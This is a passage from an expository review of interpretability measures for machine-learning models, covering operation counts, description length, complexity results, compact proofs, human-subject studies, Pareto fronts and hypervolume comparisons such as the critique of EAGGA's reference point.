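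At each branch of a decision tree, their program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes a comparison. In their example, an input that ends at depth 5 takes 17 operations, and one that ends at depth 10 of the same tree takes 32. The count for a tree therefore depends on the input as well as the model, but for logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) and neural networks, it is the same for every input. The count also depends on how the program is written. A person following the tree on paper, for example, would not count a separate check for having reached a leaf.

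*Description length* is the number of bits needed to write a model down. Unlike a count of parts, it reflects numerical precision. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use a version of it to define the size of a neural network, counting log₂a + log₂b bits for each weight a/b. A weight of 0.3127, or 3127/10000, takes about 25 bits, while a weight of 3 takes less than two. Rounding the weights of a hospital score to small whole numbers would make its description much shorter but leave the number of nonzero weights unchanged.

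### The difficulty of answering questions

Barceló and colleagues use size to compare whole model classes by how hard it is to answer questions about them. They consider classifiers with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. One question is how many features, at minimum, must change to reverse a prediction. Another is which features form the smallest set that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A third is how many combinations of the remaining features lead to a yes once some features are fixed.

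A question is easy for a model class if some algorithm always answers it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. It is hard if no such algorithm exists under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. One class is more interpretable than another with respect to a question if the question falls into a lower complexity class for it. The results were:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
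|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the prediction | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest set that guarantees the prediction | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Number of combinations that lead to a yes | Easy | Hard | Hard |

The table supports the common belief that neural networks are the least interpretable of the three, but it does not show whether trees or linear models are more interpretable. In a linear model, each feature supports or opposes the prediction by a fixed amount. To find the smallest guaranteeing set, an algorithm can rank the features by support and fix them from the top until the others cannot reverse the result. In a tree, a feature's effect depends on the branch, so no single ranking works. Counting is easy in a tree because each leaf covers a known number of combinations, which the algorithm only has to add up. In a linear model, the algorithm has to count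 how many subsets of the weights add up to more than a threshold, which is a form of the knapsack problem.

These results describe how the required computation grows in the worst case as models get larger, so they cannot rank two small models. A linear model with six yes-or-no features has only 64 possible inputs, and a computer can answer any of the three questions by trying them all. The counting question also becomes easy for linear models with small whole-number weights, such as most hospital scorecards. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a test of whether common beliefs about interpretability match a formal notion of it, and do not claim to have found the right definition. They note that the answer depends on the choice of questions.

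Researchers have since extended the analysis to nearest-neighbour models, tree ensembles and other model classes, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) surveys this work. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found that GAMs can be hard to explain despite their reputation for readability, depending on the values that features can take. If each feature has a small fixed set of values, an algorithm can try them all on each curve, so it can easily find the smallest change or the smallest guaranteeing set. If features are continuous, both tasks remain easy for GAMs built from smooth polynomial pieces but become hard for EBMs and for GAMs built from neural networks.

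Their analysis also covers whether a feature can ever change the output, which is the question behind NF. Determining this is hard in general for a GAM that outputs a yes-or-no label from discrete features. A feature's curve may vary without ever changing the label, because the other features always outweigh it, and confirming this can require searching through their combinations. Molnar and colleagues' sampling method avoids the search but can miss a feature that changes the output only in rare cases.

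### The length of a proof

Proof length is the most formal of these proxies. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried it on very small neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it runs. The measure is based on the idea that someone who understands the algorithm can prove that the network is accurate without checking every input.

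Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers inspected the weights and found that the networks give far more attention to larger numbers and copy whichever number gets the most. They then wrote 102 kinds of proof, each guaranteeing a minimum accuracy, and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

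| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.999 | 2³⁰ |
| Use the separation into components | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the full account of the algorithm | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |

The last column estimates how many free numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the structure the proof assumes. Using the separation into components makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The guarantee falls because the proof assumes the worst about everything it leaves unexplained. The network itself is the same, so its actual accuracy does not change.

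A short proof alone is not evidence of understanding, since proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no steps. Some of the short proofs that Gross and colleagues tried guaranteed almost nothing. A proof's length therefore has to be judged together with the strength of its guarantee. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that matched the simplified account more closely, which suggests that the strength of the guarantee partly measures whether the account is correct.

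The method scales poorly. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a network's matrices at once, each simplification added a small error, but the worst possible combination of those errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, so the guarantee became worthless. They expect the same problem in networks with many layers. The networks they tested had one layer and lacked some standard components of language models.

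### Comparing a linear model with a tree

Suppose a hospital has ten features for each patient and two candidate models. One is a linear model with six nonzero weights. The other is a full decision tree of depth three that uses four of the features.

| Proxy | Linear model | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Features used | 6 | 4 |
| Steps per prediction | About 12 multiplications and additions | 3 comparisons |
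| Stored parts | 7 numbers | 7 splits and 8 leaves |
| Interacting pairs | 0 | Up to 6 |

The tree is simpler by the first two proxies and the linear model by the last two. A nurse working out one patient's risk would probably prefer the tree's three questions to the linear model's twelve calculations. An auditor checking the whole model has 15 parts to go through in the tree but seven in the linear model, and can consider each of the linear model's weights separately.

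The comparison also depends on how operations are counted. Under Slack and colleagues' rules, the tree takes 11 operations instead of three, which removes most of its advantage over the linear model unless that model's count also includes looking up its weights.

Description length puts both models on a single scale, but the result depends on how precisely their numbers are stored. Identifying one of ten features takes 4 bits. If every number takes 8 bits, the linear model needs 80 bits and the tree 148. If the leaves contain only a yes or no, the tree shrinks to 92 bits. If the weights also need 16 bits each, the linear model grows to 136 bits, making the tree the shorter description.

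Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, propose a single measure for many model classes. It captures how freely a model can give different predictions for different inputs, from 0 if it must give every input the same prediction to 1 if it can set each prediction separately. For a tree, it equals the chance that two randomly chosen training cases fall in different leaves, about 0.875 with eight equally full leaves. For a linear model with six independent, normally distributed features of large variance, their formula gives about 0.83, so the hospital's two models are almost equally complex by this measure.

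However, Allerbo and Schön measure the flexibility of the model, not the complexity of the function it has learned. If LASSO starts with 100 features and sets 94 weights to zero, the model becomes much easier for a reader to understand, but their score stays the same because the model could have used all 100 features.

Combining the rows of the table into one score would require exchange rates, such as how many comparisons take as much effort as one multiplication. These rates depend on the reader and the task. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez doubt that one set of metrics could cover all interpretability methods, since the methods differ in both the features and the form of their explanations. Billa and colleagues draw a similar conclusion in their benchmark and compare sizes only within model families. Among linear models they count nonzero coefficients, and find fewer with LASSO than with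 ordinary regression, and many more with polynomial terms. Among trees they count nodes. They have no common measure of size for an EBM and a tree, so they compare those two only on predictive performance and training time.

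## Whether the size measures match what people understand

Size measures can stand in for human subjects only if people understand smaller models better. Researchers have tested this several times, but they measured different things. Some timed people as they used a model. Others tested simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict a model's output from its description. A few looked at whether people notice a model's errors or find its rules plausible.

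Smaller models were usually quicker to use and often easier to simulate, but they did not make errors easier to notice and did not seem more plausible. The table gives the results of the main experiments. A blank cell means the experiment did not cover that outcome.

| When this is lower, is the model... | Quicker to use? | Easier to simulate? | Easier to catch in an error? | More plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
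| Operations per prediction | Yes | Clearly only for trees | | |
| Number of rules | Slightly | No clear effect | | |
| Newly defined concepts | Yes | No clear effect | | |
| Repeated conditions | No clear effect | No clear effect | | |
| Features in a linear model | | Yes, if the weights are visible | No clear effect | |
| Conditions in a rule | | | | No |

### Speed and simulation

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) ran one of the earliest tests, in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. Business students with no experience of decision tables, trees or rules classified cases, checked statements about a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. According to a summary in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018), the students tended to be slower, less accurate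 and less confident with larger models, though the link was weaker in parts of the experiment. They were also faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables than with trees or rules, a difference that a count of a model's parts would not predict.

Slack and colleagues tested their operation count on 1,000 people from an online platform. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units, each using two to five features. Participants worked out the model's yes-or-no output for one input, then predicted the output after a small change to that input.

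| Correct answers | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

For the neural network, participants' answers on the changed input were not significantly better than guessing. Participants took longer as the operation count rose for all three kinds of model, and some needed more than half an hour for a neural network, but accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The neural networks always took more operations than the logistic regressions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people did worse on them because of the extra steps or for some other reason. Participants also saw the trees as flow charts and the other models as worksheets of sums, which may partly explain why they did better on trees.

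Some kinds of complexity slow people down more than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. The rules predicted which foods or medicines would suit fictional aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Of the 900 people recruited for six experiments, 367 met the inclusion criteria, mainly by passing practice questions. Each extra rule added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra term in a rule's output added about two seconds. Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that could recur in the rules, added about six seconds. Repeating a condition in more rules had no significant effect.

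These delays can make a plain count of rules misleading. If a designer removes three rules by introducing one new concept, the explanation gets shorter but takes about three seconds longer to use. This is a rough calculation, because the estimates come from separate experiments. Participants also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suspect that separate definitions make an explanation harder to scan.

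None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy first and speed second, so people given harder explanations probably took more time instead of making more mistakes. Under a strict time limit, the same complexity might cause more errors. Participants' difficulty ratings mostly matched their response times, but this is only weak evidence that they found the explanations themselves harder, since participants who worked faster also earned a higher rate of pay.

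### Noticing the model's errors

People often want an interpretable model so that they can tell when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first three, some participants had a model with two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) and others had one with eight. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The two models were about equally accurate and gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model looked to the participant.

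People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at simulating the model they were given. Those who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model were the worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. Participants with the visible two-feature model did not follow its advice more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature model. On average, both groups would have done better if they had used the model's prices unchanged.

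The test of error detection used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced it far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The number of features made little difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. Their fourth experiment supports this, because people who saw the weights no longer did worse when a warning said the apartment was unusual. They also did no worse in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model.

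A hospital therefore can't take a low feature count as evidence that its staff will catch a model's mistakes. But the researchers used the visible weights to work out which apartments the model would misprice, so a model's simplicity may help someone auditing it even if it doesn't help someone using it to make one decision after another.

### Plausibility

Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. To study plausibility, they showed online workers pairs of rules from machine-learning algorithms, usually one short and one long. The rules concerned traffic deaths by country, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Across five experiments, 390 people gave 2,958 judgments. The workers showed no general preference for shorter rules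 and slightly preferred longer ones in two of the four domains.

Longer rules may be more convincing because they describe their subject more fully. A trunk is enough to identify an elephant, but a rule that also mentions tusks, big ears and grey skin describes it better. The preference may also be a mistake. Fürnkranz and colleagues link it to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed statement to be more probable than a more general one that covers all the same cases. They chose domains in which participants could not reliably tell whether a rule was true, so the experiment measures what people accept, not whether they are right to accept it. Rule length is a poor proxy for whether users will accept a model, but this result isn't evidence against using it as a proxy for ease of use.

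Acceptance depends on more than the number of conditions. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite work by Pazzani and others in which experts found rules more acceptable if they respected monotonicity, for instance if a risk factor never counted as a sign of safety. This gives some support to measures such as NNM, the share of features with a non-monotone effect. However, NNM only measures whether features always push the prediction in the same direction, not whether experts would expect that direction.

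### Whether readers know the features

Feature counts weight all features equally, although a reader may understand some and not others. A patient probably knows what body temperature is but may never have heard of serum creatinine. The Feature Understandability Scale measures how well people understand each feature, using eight or nine questions about what it means, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. People answer on a five-point scale, and the average is the feature's score.

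Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, used the scale to choose features for predicting whether a customer would leave a telecoms company and whether a patient smoked. For each task, they took the ten features that conventional selection ranked highest and kept the five that people rated most understandable. They compared the resulting models with models that used the five highest-ranked features, and report that accuracy stayed high. Both sets of models use five features, so they are the same size when measured by feature count.

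The ratings measure how well people *think* they understand a feature, and the raters were volunteers recruited through personal networks, not the intended users. Rossberg and colleagues have not yet tested whether the new explanations help anyone. If the ratings prove valid, people would need to rate each feature only once, and a researcher could then score any number of models by adding up the ratings of their features.

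### Ordering models of the same class

Defenders of size measures can accept most of these findings. A researcher who compares two decision trees only needs a measure that puts them in the right order for the task at hand, even if it doesn't predict every outcome or work for every kind of model. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* that the number of parameters is a reasonable guide to transparency when both models belong to the same class.

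In one experiment, 186 people, nearly all without military experience, watched videos of vehicles approaching a checkpoint and classified each vehicle as civilian or hostile. One group used a sparse tree that could reach a decision after one, two or three questions. Another used a complete tree that always asked all three, and a third used a table of all eight combinations of answers. The three aids gave identical classifications, so they were equally accurate if people applied them correctly.

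| | Sparse tree | Complete tree | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Median trials needed to learn it (minimum 40) | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Average error rate | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Users who later recalled it perfectly | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

The sparse tree did better than the complete tree on every measure, as the parameter count predicts. The abstract describes all the effects as large, but the differences between the two trees were small to medium in the paper's own tests. The complete tree and the table have the same number of parameters, yet people remembered the tree much better, so the count does not predict understanding across formats.

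Some participants also simplified the larger models for themselves, so the model a person uses can be smaller than the one whose size was measured. Eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the table reported reducing it to a single rule, which was to shoot if the driver was alone and at least one other sign was hostile. Only one user of the sparse tree did so.

The within-class claim is best supported for trees. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people were slower and less accurate on inputs that took more operations. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people, including data-mining experts, 98 questions about trees that mostly had 3 to 11 leaves. The most important influence was the depth of the deepest leaf a person had to reach to answer. A large tree that classifies most patients after two splits may therefore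 be easier to use than a smaller one that usually needs five. For this reason, Piltaver and colleagues propose scoring a tree by a weighted sum of the depths of its leaves instead of by the number of leaves.

The right measure may even vary between datasets. Slack and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lage and others used people's performance to choose among decision trees. The proxy this process favoured, such as the number of nodes or the average path length, depended on the dataset.

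The evidence is weaker for other model classes. For rule sets, length predicts how quickly people answer but not how accurately, and for linear models the evidence comes mainly from the comparison of two-feature and eight-feature models. Many benchmarks count GAMs as interpretable, but none of these experiments tested them, so the experiments provide no direct evidence that people understand a GAM with ten curves better than one with twenty.

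The restriction to one task also matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that tasks differ in how much time the reader has and whether the reader wants to understand one decision or the model's general patterns. They propose a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and people's performance in the cells, which would show where a proxy can be trusted. Results from the experiments on simulation and error detection would not belong in this table, because those experiments used simplified tasks and mostly laypeople or students.

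## Combining accuracy and interpretability into one comparison

An evaluation that measures both performance and a proxy for interpretability gives at least two numbers for each model. If one model is better on both, the choice is easy. More often, the more accurate model is also larger, so the researcher needs a rule for comparing them. Some rules only remove models that are clearly worse than another model. Others pick a single winner, which requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for a simpler model.

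### Dominance

Suppose a researcher trains four models on a dataset with 20 features. The figures are invented:

| Model | AUC | Features used | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.84 | 8 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.83 | 12 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.86 | 20 | 1.00 |

One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. B dominates C because it is more accurate and uses fewer features. No model dominates A, B or D, so these three make up the *Pareto front*.

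Dominance doesn't depend on how much accuracy a feature is worth, so anyone who cares only about these two measures can reject C. But if a third measure counted interacting pairs of features, and B had three while C had none, B would no longer dominate C. The more proxies a researcher adds, the fewer models they can reject. Measurement error matters too, since C would join the front if its true AUC were 0.845 instead of 0.83.

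### Weighted scores

To choose between A, B and D, the researcher can subtract a penalty for size:

score = AUC − λ × (share of features used)

Each feature is 5% of the total, so it costs 0.05λ. The best model depends on λ:

| λ | Cost of one feature, in AUC | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.033 | Below 0.0017 | D |
| 0.033 to 0.267 | 0.0017 to 0.0133 | B |
| 0.267 to 1.2 | 0.0133 to 0.06 | A |
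| Above 1.2 | Above 0.06 | An empty model |

D's AUC is 0.02 higher than B's, and the fraction of features it uses is 0.6 higher, so the two tie at λ = 0.02/0.6, or about 0.033. The other thresholds come from the same calculation. The empty model uses no features and gives every case the same prediction, so its AUC is 0.5. C does not win at any value of λ.

The penalty depends on the share of available features that a model uses, so adding 20 columns that none of the models used would double every threshold. With λ at 0.05, the best model would then change from B to D, even though the models were the same.

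A weighted score can also miss models on the front. Suppose a fifth model, E, uses 14 features and has an AUC of 0.845. No model dominates E, because it is more accurate than B and smaller than D. But E beats B only if λ is below about 0.017, and beats D only if λ is above 0.05, so it never has the best score. This is because E lies below the straight line from B to D in a plot of AUC against size, and no model below such a line can have the best weighted score.

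Limiting model size avoids this problem. A researcher who allows at most 14 features and picks the most accurate model gets model E. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) builds such a limit into training by capping the number of patterns, features and pair terms in a sparse linear classifier. On 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic, the classifier's average AUC was within 0.014 of that of tuned boosted trees, with roughly 14 to 28 times fewer components. EBM was slightly more accurate but much larger, so neither dominates the other. However, Krishnamoorthy measures EBM's size by its lookup tables, which store a value for each interval of each curve. Someone looking at a plot sees one curve, so counting curves would make EBM look much smaller.

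### The price of interpretability

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, use the Pareto front to describe the accuracy lost by requiring a more interpretable model. They give each model an interpretability loss, which is lower for models that are easier to explain. For each level of loss, they look for the most accurate model that does not exceed it. The result is a curve rather than a single number, and it applies only to the dataset, class of models and definition of interpretability used.

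Their example of predicting a child's age from height and weight shows how to read the curve. If the interpretability loss is the number of nonzero coefficients, the lowest possible squared error is 2.04 with none, 0.42 with one and 0.25 with two. Restricting the model to one coefficient therefore raises the error by 0.17 compared with allowing two.

Bertsimas and colleagues' broader loss, which adds up the errors along the steps of an explanation, can distinguish between models of the same size. They compare two decision trees that tell apart two species of iris. Both have three splits and misclassify two of 50 flowers. One tree's first split is already fairly accurate, while the other's is poor and only makes sense after the later splits. The trees score the same on number of splits, but the broader loss is lower for the tree with the more accurate first split.

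They also apply the method to average test scores at Californian schools. They start from a linear model that uses only the share of students with subsidised lunches and has an error of 0.122. Four changes reduce the error to 0.097, compared with a minimum of 0.095. The first change adds the district's average income and leaves the error at 0.122, but it prepares for the second, which corrects the coefficient for lunches. The third and fourth add the share of English learners and spending per student.

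To trace the curve, Bertsimas and colleagues minimise error plus λ times the loss for many values of λ. They point out that this misses some models on the front, for the same reason the weighted score misses E. In a plot for the children's ages, they mark the missing stretches with a dashed line.

### Hypervolume

Some algorithms produce a set of models, and researchers most often compare these sets by their *hypervolume*. To calculate it, the researcher chooses a reference point with poor values on every measure. With two measures, each model covers a rectangle containing every combination of values that is no better than the model's and no worse than the reference point's. The hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, counting overlaps once. With three or more measures, it is a volume.

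Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) explain in *The Hypervolume Indicator* that a set that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume if the reference point is suitably placed, and that a dominated model adds nothing. Among the four invented models, A covers an area of 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225 when the reference point has an AUC of 0.5 and a feature share of 1. B adds 0.60 × 0.04 = 0.024, for a total of 0.249. C adds nothing because it lies inside B's rectangle.

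D also adds nothing, although it is the most accurate model and on the front. It uses every feature, so its rectangle has no width. If the reference point moved to a feature share of 1.1, D would add 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002.

The choice of reference point can reverse a comparison. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) gives an example with two measures, both better when lower. One set has two extreme solutions, (0, 5) and (5, 0), and the other has four moderate ones, (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). With the reference point at (6, 6), the moderate set scores higher, 19 to 11, but with the point at (11, 11), the extreme set scores higher, 96 to 94. According to *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), researchers often place the point slightly beyond the worst values on the front,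 for example by multiplying them by 1.1.

### EAGGA and its reference point

In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Schneider, Bischl and Thomas used hypervolume to test EAGGA, an algorithm that searches for accurate models with low relative counts of features (NF), interacting pairs (NI) and non-monotone effects (NNM). EAGGA trains XGBoost models under different restrictions and returns a set of them.

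Each candidate combines ordinary XGBoost settings with a division of the features into groups. The model ignores the features in the first group. Features in any other group can interact only with each other, and each group has a rule on whether its effects must be monotone. For example, a candidate for hospital data might ignore weight, let age and blood pressure interact freely, and put respiratory rate in its own group, where predicted risk can only rise as the rate increases.

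EAGGA creates new candidates by copying a group from one candidate into another and deleting the duplicates, or by moving features between groups at random. It then keeps the candidates closest to the front, preferring those where the front is thinly covered. It gets its starting groups from quick tests of which features, pairs and directions look useful. Without these tests, the search began more slowly but usually caught up.

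Schneider and colleagues ran EAGGA on 20 yes-or-no classification tasks with 4 to 970 features, repeating each run ten times. They compared EAGGA's set of models with a set of one EBM, one random forest, one XGBoost model and one elastic net (a linear model with a penalty similar to LASSO's). Each method had eight hours of computing time. EAGGA's hypervolume, averaged over the ten runs, was larger on every task.

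However, the reference point has an AUC of 0 and the value 1 for each of the three counts. The volume that a model covers on its own is therefore

AUC × (1 − NF) × (1 − NI) × (1 − NNM)

If a model uses every feature, NF is 1 and the volume is zero, whatever its AUC. Schneider and colleagues always set NF to 1 for EBM, so EBM can never add anything to the competitors' hypervolume. Their published results for one task, predicting days with high ozone from 72 features, make it possible to check this:

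| Model | AUC | NF | NI | NNM | Volume on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0 |
| XGBoost | 0.915 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.839 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Elastic net | 0.894 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.186 |
| EAGGA, one feature | 0.802 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.791 |
| EAGGA, five features | 0.878 | 0.069 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.806 |
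| EAGGA, most accurate | 0.906 | 0.431 | 0.148 | 0.431 | 0.250 |

Schneider and colleagues add an empty model, which covers 0.5 by itself, to both sides. With it, the four competitors reach 0.582. The elastic net contributes all of the extra 0.082, and the other three add nothing here. EAGGA's one-feature model has an AUC of 0.802 and reaches 0.798 together with the empty model. That is enough to beat the competitors, even though they include models with AUCs of 0.902 and 0.915.

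No EAGGA model dominates EBM on this task. Only one is more accurate, and it has many more interacting pairs. EBM is therefore on the Pareto front, but it adds nothing to the hypervolume. Even if the reference point were moved to 1.1 on the three counts, EBM would add less than 0.0001. The hypervolume result shows that EAGGA finds small models that are missing from a set of methods tuned only for AUC, but it doesn't show that EAGGA's models are better than EBMs. A fairer test would include several EBMs, for instance trained on feature subsets of different sizes.

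Schneider and colleagues also counted how often an EAGGA model dominated each competitor, a comparison that does not use the reference point. On average, EAGGA dominated the EBM in 46% of runs, the elastic net in 30%, XGBoost in 40% and the random forest in 81%.

The 46% still needs careful interpretation. EBM has the worst possible score on NF and NNM, so an EAGGA model only has to match it on AUC and NI to dominate it. On about nine tasks, EBM was often too slow to tune within eight hours, so the researchers used its default settings instead. They also scored all of EAGGA's models on the test data but only one EBM, which gave EAGGA more chances of a lucky score. The ozone results show signs of such noise. One of the 16 models that EAGGA returned as its front has 16 features and a test AUC of 0.873, but the five-feature model in the table dominates it.

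The result for XGBoost is better evidence of whether simpler models are less accurate. In 40% of runs, EAGGA found a model that matched or beat the AUC of an XGBoost model tuned for AUC alone, while doing at least as well on all three counts. On some tasks where EAGGA fell short, the loss in AUC was small. On a task with 308 features, its most accurate models averaged an AUC of about 0.860 with 29% of the features, compared with 0.864 for XGBoost with all of them.

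A second experiment is fairer because both methods produced a set of models. Schneider and colleagues compared EAGGA with a standard search that optimized the same four goals over XGBoost's ordinary settings, without feature groups. EAGGA usually had the larger hypervolume and did worse only on tasks with few features. This supports searching over feature groups, although the reference point still favours very small models.

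No search of this kind guarantees that its models are on the true Pareto front, because it may have missed a better one. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, offer a partial guarantee for post-hoc explanations. They take candidates from an ordinary search over accuracy and explainability, then ensure that no solution is dominated by another in its immediate neighbourhood. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) also applies the Pareto front to post-hoc explanations. It proposes explaining an ensemble with a few of its own decision nodes, chosen for performance, accuracy and complexity.

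### Scores that include expert opinion

Some researchers add expert opinion because they cannot use feature counts to compare a neural network with a word list. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues did this in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025) for models that predict star ratings from Amazon reviews. They used 10,000 reviews from each of four product categories, split evenly across the five star ratings, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

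Twenty experts rated six kinds of model from 1 (most interpretable) to 5 for simplicity, transparency and explainability. Atrey and colleagues divided each average rating by the highest one for that criterion and gave each criterion a weight of 0.2. They also divided each model's number of parameters by that of the largest model and gave the result a weight of 0.4. A higher total means a less interpretable model. Most of the models also need a method that turns text into numbers, and the researchers gave these methods scores of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 based on common perceptions in the field. The score of a combined model is the sum of the scores of its parts.

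Across 26 models, accuracy tended to rise as interpretability fell, but the link was weak. One of the best models was a logistic regression that used the words of the review and the rating predicted by BERT, a pretrained language model. Its accuracy averaged 55.4% across the four categories, compared with 54.6% for BERT alone. Adding BERT's predicted rating to naive Bayes, a simple model that treats words as independent, made it less accurate. The comparison also reflects how well each tool fits the task, since the version of BERT had already been trained on product reviews, while the simplest model was a word list designed for social media.

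The parameter term has a weight of 0.4, but it barely affects the score of any model except BERT. BERT has 183.7 million parameters and the next largest model has 67,845, so the term is 0.4 for BERT and below 0.001 for every other model. Recalculating the scores from the expert ratings alone, with equal weights, changes the order of the models. The first three models below use TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rarer ones.

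| Model | Average accuracy | Published score | Score without parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50.5% | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Support vector machine | 50.7% | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| Neural network | 50.8% | 1.07 | 1.40 |
| BERT | 54.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the published weights, BERT already counts as more interpretable than a small neural network. Without the parameter term, it also overtakes the support vector machine. This happens because each system's score is the sum of its parts, and the smaller models incur a 0.50 penalty for turning text into numbers, which BERT does internally without a separate penalty. The weights hardly matter when the six kinds of model are scored on their own, since the experts' ratings and the parameter counts put them in nearly the same order.

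Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, avoid numerical weights. They predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and temporary bike lanes. For most types of model, they fitted a small, a large and a tuned version. They ranked all the models by type, using an order from the literature, and within each type by number of parameters.

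Among the intrinsically interpretable models, less interpretable ones tended to predict better, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Among black boxes, the correlation was −0.05. For tuned models only, the correlations were 0.38 for interpretable models and 0.20 for black boxes. Obster and colleagues conclude that the trade-off exists among interpretable models but not among black boxes. They also found that interpretable boosting models often predicted better than black boxes, so the trade-off among interpretable models does not mean that all of them predict worse than black boxes.

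Ranking by type first is an extreme weighting, because the largest model of one type always counts as more interpretable than the smallest model of the next, however many parameters separate them. Obster and colleagues acknowledge that the order of types is subjective and that published orders disagree. When they ranked models by the logarithm of the number of parameters instead, larger models predicted better in both groups, and the difference between the groups was not quite significant (p = 0.051). The finding that black boxes have no trade-off therefore depends on how the study ranks them.

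They also argue that the link with predictive performance helps validate their scale. This is circular, because the study uses the scale to test whether that link exists. A scale that ranked models by how well they predict would show the same link without measuring interpretability.

Weights can also enter a comparison that reports a Pareto front. Shankar and Cohen (2026), in *Genetic Generalized Additive Models*, searched for GAMs that predict Californian house prices from eight features. They plotted prediction error against a complexity penalty:

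C = 0.70U + 0.30S

S is the share of features the model uses, and U is the average width of the confidence intervals around the model's curves, relative to the range of the prices. In all five runs, the most accurate GAM found had a lower error and a lower penalty than a standard GAM that used all eight features, and so dominated it. The model selected as the best compromise had a much lower penalty than either, but was less accurate than the standard GAM in three of the five runs.

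The front depends on the two weights. Dropping four of the eight features lowers C by 0.15, but an increase of about 0.21 in U cancels the gain. U is also a questionable proxy for interpretability, since it measures how precisely the data determine a curve. A reader may find a curve with wide intervals just as easy to follow, and the wide intervals correctly indicate that the data provide little information about its shape.

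## How much accuracy interpretable models lose on tabular data

On tabular data (data in rows and columns), the best interpretable models are usually slightly less accurate than boosted trees. They are clearly less accurate than the pretrained networks that have led the main benchmark since late 2025. On some datasets the loss in accuracy is too small to measure, and researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether such datasets are typical.

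### The dispute

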